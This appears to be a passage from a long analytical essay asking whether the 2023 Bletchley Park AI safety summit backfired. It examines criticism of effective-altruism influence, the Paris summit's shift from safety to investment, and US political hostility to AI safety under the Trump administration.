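The Citizens argued from these ties that the influence of "Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" made clear why the summit's agenda included distant risks but not immediate harms. Neither outlet produced minutes, emails or witnesses to show that anyone's funding had changed a decision. The profiles end with questions, such as why Krueger had a post and researchers with a different outlook did not.

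Christiano's role raised a possible conflict of interest that deserved an explanation whatever one thinks of EA, because he was advising the taskforce while ARC, which he had co-founded, was one of its technical partners. Public bodies usually handle such conflicts by having people declare their interests and stay out of the decisions concerned, and the taskforce promised in its progress report that appointments would follow the department's normal policy. Byline Times asked the department what that meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. It got no response, and neither outlet printed replies from the four people named. A public register of interests would have cost little and answered much of the story.

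Politico made the broadest claim. In one sentence of *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a long investigation of American AI policy published on 13 October, Politico said that EA-affiliated researchers "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. It named none of these researchers, and Britain was not regulating advanced AI at the time. Byline Times pointed its readers to another Politico story, about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda.

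The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a simpler account of how the subject reached Downing Street, tracing AISI to Sunak's meeting with the three company heads in May 2023. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". A prime minister would probably listen to the heads of a fast-growing industry even if no philosophical movement backed them.

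Still, the company route and the EA route overlapped. Politico reported that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement that Sunak read out at the Royal Society, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. EA money therefore helped to produce the warning that the prime minister repeated. This helps explain how the warning became prominent, but it is little evidence about whether the warning was right, since many of the scientists who signed it did not need Moskovitz's money to form a view.

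### EA as a label in American politics

Washington had its own controversy before Bletchley. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the institute in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, in spring 2023, and $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology since the center's launch. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said it had gone to about 40 congressional staff.

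The critics in that story mostly wanted more regulation, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and that bias, misinformation and privacy would drop off the agenda. Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not select for belief in long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy,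 and RAND said that funders could not influence its findings. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress had so few technical staff of its own.

Technology investors attacked AI safety from the opposite direction. On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which treated "existential risk" as one of several names for a campaign against technology. Christiano later took a post at the American AI Safety Institute and met the same hostility there as in Britain. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented the institute as part of a pattern of EA influence over the government. The insult "doomer" suited both people who thought AI safety was a distraction from civil rights and people who wanted no rules at all.

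At least two prominent American opponents mentioned Britain. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, for failing to register as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces much of his letter. Cruz complained that the centre had research collaborations with AISI, that the two were holding an invitation-only conference in San Francisco, and that AISI was opening an office in the city. He was attacking the institution that Bletchley had launched, but the published passages do not mention EA or the summit. Cruz accused the centre of pursuing "left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among AI's risks, and he spent more words on European rules and censorship.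 In Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), the reporter, not Cruz, mentioned Britain's summit alongside the letter.

The other was David Sacks, an investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, dated 31 May 2025, Sacks said that Anthropic had spread a false alarm over bioweapons, that Sunak "got very interested in this cause", and that this "led to the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park". He also described Open Philanthropy's grantees as fronts for an EA ideology whose goal was global control of computing power.

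This is direct evidence that a senior American official connected Bletchley with EA, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that the summit tied AI safety to disputes about EA. Sacks described the summit as a result of the scare, and Sunak as one of the people taken in by it. The timing is also doubtful, because Anthropic's best-known public warning about bioweapons, to the US Senate, came in July 2023, after Sunak had announced the summit. Sacks's argument would have been almost the same without Bletchley, which took up only a sentence or two. He spent far longer on the Biden administration's executive order, its limits on chip exports, the former Biden officials whom Anthropic had hired, and Moskovitz's donations to left-wing causes.

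Events that week also explain the attack better than anything in Britain does. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, an exasperated rebuttal, points out that Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and that the news site Semafor had just reported on Anthropic's lobbying against it. It also denies the factual core of the charge, saying that neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy was calling for a pause in AI development, and that Anthropic had declined to endorse California's main AI safety bill even after winning changes that softened it. Sacks acknowledged on the podcast that there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control, but he thought China winning the race was the more likely danger.

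The label stuck to Anthropic after that. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that EA billionaires had financed with more than $1 billion. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a reply from the writer Matthew Adelstein, who observed that most people's fears about AI concerned cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires had paid to publicize.

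In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said Anthropic had "cloaked" itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, in a statement reproduced in a forum post, *Department of War*. The two sides were in a contract dispute in which, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company had refused to allow two uses of its model, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither use has much to do with longtermism. By this stage "effective altruism" was an insult for a company that had defied the administration, and Bletchley played no visible part in the dispute.

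### Who has heard of effective altruism

All this assumes an audience that knows what EA is. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term. When respondents had to explain effective altruism in their own words, the estimate fell to between 1% and 2%, and to under 1% with stricter marking. Four per cent said they had heard of Open Philanthropy, compared with 16% for FTX and 62% for OpenAI.

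Most of those who did know of EA liked it, with 65–70% positive and 20–28% negative. In the group's 2024 survey, *Pulse 2024*, the split on the stricter marking was 51% to 38%. These percentages come from very few people (1% of 5,600 is only 56), so the apparent improvement since 2024 may be chance. There is some sign of the scandal in the 2025 survey. Among people who met the strict test, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not.

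The gap between Democrats and Republicans may matter more for American politics. Respondents who had never heard of EA read a short description of it, which mentioned AI as one of the causes it supports. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans. Approval had slipped since 2024, most noticeably among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education, but the surveys don't show why.

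No survey appears to have tested whether learning about EA makes people less willing to support AI regulation, or to have measured the same things in Britain. But low awareness limits the possible effect. If 2% of Americans know what EA is, and all of them turned against AI regulation because of it, support would fall by at most two percentage points. Any serious damage must be among the few thousand politicians, officials, journalists and donors who know the term. Many of them studied at elite universities, whose graduates are more likely to have heard of EA.

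### What the association costs now

In the United States, a connection to Anthropic can lead to the loss of a government post. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that in 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns after four days as head of the federal body that tests AI models, because of his ties to the company. The donors are also still targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sacks, by then out of his White House post, had started his own political fund for AI. Yet the label has not kept AI safety off the agenda. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how, by May, officials who had mocked doomers were discussing government review of new models, possibly similar to Britain's.

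AISI has faced less criticism over EA. The subject still comes up in Europe, where Müller and Spielkamp cite the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human direction, as an example of money following longtermist priorities. But when AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the body's change of name in February 2025, it objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. This is nearly the opposite of critics' complaint in 2023 that the taskforce was too absorbed in speculation.

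British politicians do not seem to mind the association much either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, advises campaigners to stop opening with extinction when they address the public, but it credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Such a small team would probably have struggled if EA's reputation had made AI safety toxic at Westminster.

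Official backing made a small network's influence a legitimate public question. Before the taskforce, British coverage was about donations to a parliamentary group and one shadow minister's adviser. Afterwards, it was about who was guiding £100 million of public money. Sunak could have kept the same agenda and given The Citizens far less to report if his advisers had been more varied and interests had been openly declared, so this part of the harm came more from the appointments than from the framing.

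Official backing also gave AI safety a source of support outside the effective altruism network. AISI's interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the reference article *AI Security Institute*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI now advertises more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, in a field that had depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. The separation is incomplete, because the Alignment Project takes money from philanthropists as well as governments and companies. But British researchers can now apply to a government department for funding to study loss of control over AI, and MPs can question a minister about the results.

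## Did it provoke the turn away from safety at the Paris summit?

While AISI was supporting research on loss of control in Britain, the international summits that began at Bletchley moved away from the subject. South Korea, which hosted the second in May 2024, stayed fairly close to the British agenda. The French government deliberately changed the agenda for the third, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair, and the official in charge explained why. If the frontier-safety framing provoked a reaction anywhere, Paris is therefore a likely place to find it.

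### What France changed

South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the title, calling its meeting the AI Seoul Summit. France called its own the "AI Action Summit". It was far larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A preview by Neuillé (2025), *From Safety To Action*, lists the five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend them all. The agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

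Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. President Emmanuel Macron had put Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, in charge of the summit. She opened it by saying it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to China Daily (2025). Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which had grown out of Bletchley, got a side event in a back room. Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris had no place in the programme to present them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised", and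 that participating organisations hurriedly arranged their own sessions on these subjects in hotels around the city.

It is a slight overstatement to say that the Paris summit turned away from safety. Its press material presented the trust theme as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and described safety and security as "central to trust". A week before the summit, France announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI systems. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed this but noted that INESIA was mainly a joint programme of existing bodies, with no new resources.

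### Who signed the declaration

Reports disagree about how many countries signed the final statement. The Élysée, the French president's office, appears to have issued two lists dated 11 February. The list with the English text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so the actual count is 57. It also names 15 organisations, including the UN, the software company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The list with the official French translation, the Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries. It names only two other bodies, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English copy on the website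 of the Prime Minister of Canada has the same 60 names.

The best count of signatories is therefore 58 countries and two international bodies. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its figure of 61 to the Élysée, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, but neither number matches a published list.

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed the Paris summit's statement, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and Wildeford noted that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines did not sign either.

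Most of the statement concerns access to AI in poorer countries, open models, market concentration, jobs and energy. In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which they call essential to international cooperation on AI safety, note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise more work on information integrity and transparency. The statement omits the Bletchley Declaration's passages on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and on keeping advanced systems aligned with human intent. Critics complained that it did not mention existential risk, though the Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned it by name either.

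The Americans gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. CSIS reported that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the vice-president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so a text closer to the Bletchley declaration is unlikely to have persuaded him.

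Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. A government spokesperson quoted by HRD said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of it and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Keir Starmer's office told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

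Few observers took the British explanation entirely at face value. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green saw a strategic alignment with Washington and an older British preference for a less precautionary approach than the EU's. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could show a willingness to defend Bletchley's legacy. The sustainability agreement counts a little against alignment with Washington, since the environment was one of the subjects to which the Americans reportedly objected. A preference for light regulation is also a poor reason to reject a statement that contained no rules. Still, Starmer may well have wanted to avoid a public split with an American administration that was three weeks old, and his spokesperson would not have said so. Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute within days, which fits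 the national security explanation. Both motives probably played a part, and neither suggests that Britain was embarrassed by what it had started at Bletchley.

### Bouverot's explanation

The fullest account of French thinking comes from Bouverot's podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). The host asked whether France had changed "safety" to "action" to include everybody. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". "So yes, we wanted something else," she said. She explained that they used "action" because, after two summits, people needed to see that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

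Later in the conversation, she asked what a summit about frontier models or red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean for citizens around the world. She would rather discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate, and she wanted a conversation that was not only for "the happy few".

These remarks are a direct response to Bletchley, but the focus on catastrophic risk was only part of what she wanted to change. She also disliked the small guest list and the reliance on promises. She praised the earlier summits for bringing people together and securing voluntary commitments, but said governments had to stop making more of them and move to technical standards and published results. Many people who worry about catastrophe would agree with her about that. She also planned to keep a track on testing.

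The date of the podcast, 19 July 2024, matters because Donald Trump's victory was still more than three months away. Bouverot said she did not know how the American election would turn out. A week later she called for "concrete action" in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) says that working groups for the summit had been meeting since summer 2024.

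| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France agrees to host a later summit in the series |
| March 2024 | Macron receives a report on national AI strategy from a commission that Bouverot co-chaired |
| 21 May 2024 | Macron announces new AI investment on the day he joins the Seoul summit by video link |
| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains the name "AI Action Summit" |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the American election |
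| January 2025 | India's role as co-chair becomes public; Trump takes office |
| 7 February 2025 | EU officials circulate the text of the statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | The summit takes place |

The new name and the broader agenda came from France while Joe Biden was still president, after Harris had called for a wider definition of safety, so they were not concessions to Trump.

By February 2025 Bouverot had become blunter. In an interview a few days before the summit, she said that France was "broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park". She described the British summit as part of "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new and had captured the public's imagination, and said there was no current evidence of a risk that AI would escape human control. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised a similar "shift from science fiction to reality".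 She was not consistent, because her own article from the same month, Bouverot (2025), *AI Action Summit Priorities to Ensure Shared Prosperity*, includes loss of control among the concerns that AI raises. She also did not claim that France had led the change, telling the interviewer, "We didn't make that change in the global discourse."

Bouverot's testimony makes it somewhat more likely that France was reacting to the British framing, but it remains quite plausible that France simply wanted investment. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. An envoy who was reacting would very probably say what Bouverot said in July (say, a probability of 0.8). An envoy who wanted investment might also say it (say, 0.4), because she had to explain the new name somehow and "on the front foot" is how people talk about growth. With these invented figures, the probability that France was reacting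 rises from 50% to 67%. Her testimony is stronger evidence than the usual complaint from a long-standing critic, because she was the organiser and spoke before anyone had attacked her summit.

### Mistral, investment and the fear of falling behind

Macron's speech closing the first day supports the industrial explanation much more strongly. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or any risk of catastrophe. He announced €109 billion of investment in France, advertised 35 data-centre sites and a surplus of nuclear electricity, and declared the country "back in the race". He urged European companies to buy European, citing a deal that day between Peugeot, Citroën and Mistral, the French AI developer, and promised simpler rules because Europe was "most of the time too slow". He told the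 audience "You have to choose Europe and France for AI" and said this was "exactly what this summit is about".

Macron was talking to investors and left regulation for the heads of government to discuss the next day, so his aims may have been less commercial than they seemed in the speech. But if his main purpose had been to correct British alarmism, he probably would have mentioned it somewhere.

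France also had these aims before the summit. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2018. In May 2024 Macron told technology executives at the Élysée that the city of lights would become "the city of artificial intelligence" (Davies, 2024, for Euronews). The French government committed about €2.5 billion to the plan (*L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation*, 2024).

Mistral gave the French government good reason to avoid a summit that scrutinised companies' safety promises, whatever it thought of Sunak's speeches. Investors valued the company at more than $6 billion by the time of the summit, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* pointed out that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its co-founders. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules, which opponents argued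 could be lethal for Mistral. According to Neuillé, France voted for the Act only after winning amendments. Mistral had promised a safety framework in Seoul, but Wildeford could find no sign of one by February.

Other Europeans shared the worry about falling behind. *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025) described Europe as at risk of trailing the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in Paris about Europe's place in the "global race". She said that the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time for action (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She seems to have regarded Bletchley as a stage that governments had completed rather than as a mistake.

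There is also some evidence of what leaders discussed in private. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built than in safety. One would expect this if money was the cause, although the executives needed data centres and may not have been neutral witnesses.

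### India and the American demand

India had its own reasons to want a different summit. In his Paris speech, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for wide access to AI, especially in poorer countries. In March 2024 his government had told companies to get permission before releasing certain models, then backed down when the industry protested, an episode with no obvious connection to Bletchley.

But India probably did not cause the change of name, since its role as co-chair became public only half a year later. It may have influenced the agenda before then. Singh and Verdier wrote *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* as the Indian and French co-chairs of a working group that had met for seven months before the summit, which suggests its work began in the summer of 2024. In July, Bouverot was already promising to help countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast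 Asia get computing power, data and training, a request she said she heard wherever she travelled. Giving bias and misinformation equal time at the British summit would not have met that request, which was more for a share of the technology than for protection from it.

The American explanation is weaker than it first appears. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported on the first day that the United States had insisted on keeping existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations out of the statement. But the published text has a passage on AI and energy, makes sustainability a priority and refers several times to the United Nations. If the Americans did make those demands, they failed to get two of the three and then refused to sign.

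The timing also leaves little room for American influence on the statement. The Council of the European Union's note *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials had a text ready for adoption on 7 February, less than three weeks after Trump took office. Transformer had leaked a draft the week before the summit and found the final version identical to it. American pressure in late January could still have removed a sentence or two on catastrophic risk, and only an earlier draft would show whether it did. Bouverot had wanted to talk about other things since July, so she would not have needed much persuading.

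### People who welcomed the change and people who did not

Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, was the most enthusiastic about the turn. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, hoped that Paris would "once and for all marginalize" existential risk, which he considered a distraction. But he wanted governments to concentrate on the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Two of those were on Bletchley's main agenda, and he praised the British and American institutes for testing models for such dangers before release. He objected mostly to the term "AI safety", which he argued had always suggested machines out of control, so many people took the institutes for "hot-beds of concern about existential risk" when their work was more practical.

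This is useful evidence for the claim of backfire because MacCarthy wanted the testing to continue and thought the label was hindering it. But he did not blame Britain for the label, which he traced to the open letters of spring 2023. He thought policymakers had adopted "AI safety" as a vague term that would placate the people he called doomers without committing governments to their fears.

Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford also welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, and preferred the Paris statement's attention to human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work. But they were disappointed that democratic governments had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation, and they expected American pressure to pull Europe further towards deregulation. Neither they nor MacCarthy wanted the summits to drop safety in favour of promoting investment.

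On the other side, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the Paris summit an embarrassing failure and attributed it to national self-interest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Transformer that ignoring catastrophic risk in the summit's statement was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others in AI safety had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing, and attributed the change to a desire to accelerate AI and adapt to the American election. He argued that combining extreme risks with inclusion and present harms at one summit would aggravate tensions between the people who cared about each, and that a narrow focus on security would win support more easily in Washington. He did not suggest that Bletchley's narrow focus had provoked the change. Campos and Touzet preferred two tracks at future summits,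 one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that discussion of present-day harms was also "notably muted" helps to separate the explanations. If France had been responding mainly to the unions and rights groups who felt shut out of Bletchley, discussion of those harms should have replaced discussion of catastrophe. The statement and the working groups did cover jobs and the environment, and the union leader Christy Hoffman warned from the platform that AI would displace many millions of workers, but the speeches that got attention were about investment. Bouverot had told reporters that she did not want to spend the time "talking only about the risks", as quoted in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025). That objection covers present-day harms, such as biased hiring tools, as well as catastrophe.

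### Whether the mood lasted

Wildeford predicted in February 2025 that the turn away from safety would not last. He said the consensus on AI had been very different in each year since 2022, and he expected it to be "quite different" again in 2026. Many outcomes would have fit that forecast, but he did indicate a direction by comparing the swing to the public's early dismissal of COVID and later overreaction.

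India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes, so Bletchley's main subject again got only a fraction of the programme. Many people who work on AI in India and similar countries sincerely wanted safety to have a wider meaning. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* summarises a discussion in which speakers complained about systems that exclude tribal languages, the exploitation of workers who label data, and the environmental effects of data centres. New Delhi's agenda was not fully independent of Paris's, because India had co-chaired the Paris summit and its working group on governance. But by then three hosts in a row had left "safety" out of the title, and nobody had turned the series back towards frontier risk.

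Outside the summits, opinion changed much as Wildeford expected. When Macron hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026, the leaders promised closer coordination on both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, had alarmed security experts. Sixteen months after the Paris summit, Macron was leading talks on frontier AI because a new model had made the danger harder to dismiss. That suggests opinion depends mostly on what the technology has done lately. If Bletchley had permanently discredited the subject in France, Macron would have been slower to return to it.

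### How much of the change Bletchley explains

The Paris summit did set safety back, in substance as well as tone. The summits were a rare occasion for ministers from Washington, Beijing and Europe to discuss frontier risk with the leading companies, and France used its turn as host for other purposes. Governments passed up the chance to question companies about the promises they had made in Seoul, and some European officials told CSIS afterwards that they were thinking of asking for the summits to end. The damage was limited, because AISI went on testing models and several large companies still published safety frameworks around the time of the summit.

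The timing is consistent with the Paris summit's name and agenda being a reaction to Bletchley, but French industrial policy began years earlier. The causal link is unusually clear because Bouverot knew what Britain had done, was responsible for changing it, and said on the record that she wanted something else. This evidence is about as direct as the unions' complaints about the guest list.

It is hard to show that Bletchley's narrow focus caused the turn, because much of what drove it would have been present even if Sunak had held a broader summit that gave present-day harms equal footing. Bouverot could still have objected that safety keeps people from taking the initiative, and that meetings were producing only promises. Macron would still have wanted data centres, customers for Mistral and simpler European rules, and India would still have wanted access to computing power. A larger,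 more varied guest list might have removed the complaint about "the happy few", and a broader agenda would have been harder to dismiss as science fiction, although the extinction warning of May 2023 would have remained an easy target. France would also have had less to sideline, because the company frameworks and Bengio's report owed a good deal to Bletchley's focus on frontier AI.

The British framing therefore probably explains much of the rhetoric about science fiction, some of the decision to drop the word "safety", and little of the turn towards investment. Without it, France would most likely have held a similar summit, perhaps with different branding.

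## Did it turn US policy against AI safety?

JD Vance, the American vice-president, made the bluntest attack on AI safety at the Paris summit, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Over the following months the administration undid or renamed much of what Joe Biden's officials had set up. Then, in June 2026, it began deciding when companies could release their most capable models. If the Bletchley summit helped turn the administration against safety, there should be some sign of that in the reasons officials gave in 2025. The events of 2026 suggest how long any effect lasted.

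### What Vance said in Paris

Vance said his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been in the title of the meeting "a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He must have meant Bletchley, because "safety" was already gone from the title of the Seoul summit. Later he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

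He did not otherwise refer to the British summit. He never named Britain, Sunak or AISI, and he said nothing about extinction or machines escaping human control. In a speech of about fifteen minutes, he made four main points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of "ideological bias", and it should help workers. His examples of bad regulation were the EU's rules on online content and personal data. He complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that allies were driving reliable power off their grids.

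Vance's passage on incumbents comes closer to the events of 2023. He said that the most aggressive regulation was very often demanded by companies that already led the market, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andrew Ng had made much the same argument before Bletchley. The question is fair, but it is about the companies, which had been asking for rules before Sunak announced his summit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that by late May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive was testifying to Congress and warning of human extinction. The charge also fits British policy badly, since Sunak had promised not to rush to regulate.

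Vance's example of bias was an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. He accused governments, businesses and non-profits of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". If the Bletchley summit had given bias and misinformation as much weight as weapons, as its critics wanted, Vance would have had more to attack.

Near the end he compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands". He added that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He had also promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened Americans. So he was arguing about priorities and left room to take some dangers seriously.

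Vance's speech shows that the Bletchley summit was familiar enough for him to contrast his message with it in front of heads of government, which is a real drawback of having put "safety" in the title. But the speech is weak evidence that Bletchley influenced US policy. A vice-president who wanted deregulation for other reasons would have been about as likely to use the line, and Trump had already repealed Biden's order on AI by then.

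### Cruz's complaint about British bodies

The most direct link between Bletchley and American hostility is the letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent to the attorney general on 21 November 2024. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), starts with AISI, though much of it is an accusation against the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cruz argued that European governments had moved from regulating American technology in Europe to regulating it inside the United States, and his first example was AISI's conference in San Francisco that week. He called AISI Britain's "AI regulator", although ministers had said in the institute's founding paper, which he cited in a footnote, that it was not a regulator.

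Cruz also objected to an April 2024 memorandum in which the American and British institutes agreed to align how they evaluated models, and complained that Biden's officials had not shown it to Congress. He named Bengio as the author of a "UK-backed" report. AISI and the report both came out of the Bletchley summit, and the memorandum and the conference depended on AISI. Unlike Vance, Cruz knew in detail what Britain had set up and said it was the problem.

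But Cruz was complaining about censorship, not the focus on catastrophe. He wrote that technocrats and academics defined risks to safety as "disinformation", "bias and underrepresentation" and "risks to the environment", and that they wanted standards that would let officials censor what Americans read. He quoted Bengio's warning about "epidemics of automated fake news", but did not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. The harms that angered him were mostly ones that Bletchley's organisers had left to other forums, so a broader British summit would have confirmed his suspicions.

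The letter is therefore decent evidence that Britain's new institutions irritated a senior Republican, but it also suggests that their narrow focus was not the reason. Without the summit, Cruz would have lost his first example but kept most of the rest: the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order, a Council of Europe treaty, the EU's dispute with Elon Musk's company X, and the fear of falling behind China.

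Cruz kept making the argument after Trump took office, but he said less about Britain. Kraus reports that in April 2025 he accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Lance Gooden, another Texas Republican, asked for a similar investigation in July 2026. According to a press release from his office, he was worried about "foreign adversaries", state-backed propaganda and obscure funding.

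### The reasons for the decisions of 2025

The table lists Cruz's letter and Vance's speech alongside the administration's main decisions. A dash means that officials were not reported to have given that reason.

| Decision or statement | Biden | Free speech and bias | Industry | China and other adversaries | Bletchley or Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz's letter, November 2024 | His order on AI and his deals with Europeans | Safety standards as censorship | "Anti-innovation" policies | Falling behind China | AISI, its conference and office, Bengio's report |
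| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | "Radical practices" | – | Slower innovation | Losing the lead to China | – |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | – | "Ideological bias" | Overregulation, energy, incumbents | "Authoritarian regimes" | The 2023 summit's title |
| Renaming of the US institute, June 2025 | – | "Censorship" | Limits on innovators | Adversaries' AI systems | – |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | – | "Cultural agendas" | Red tape | Winning the race | – |
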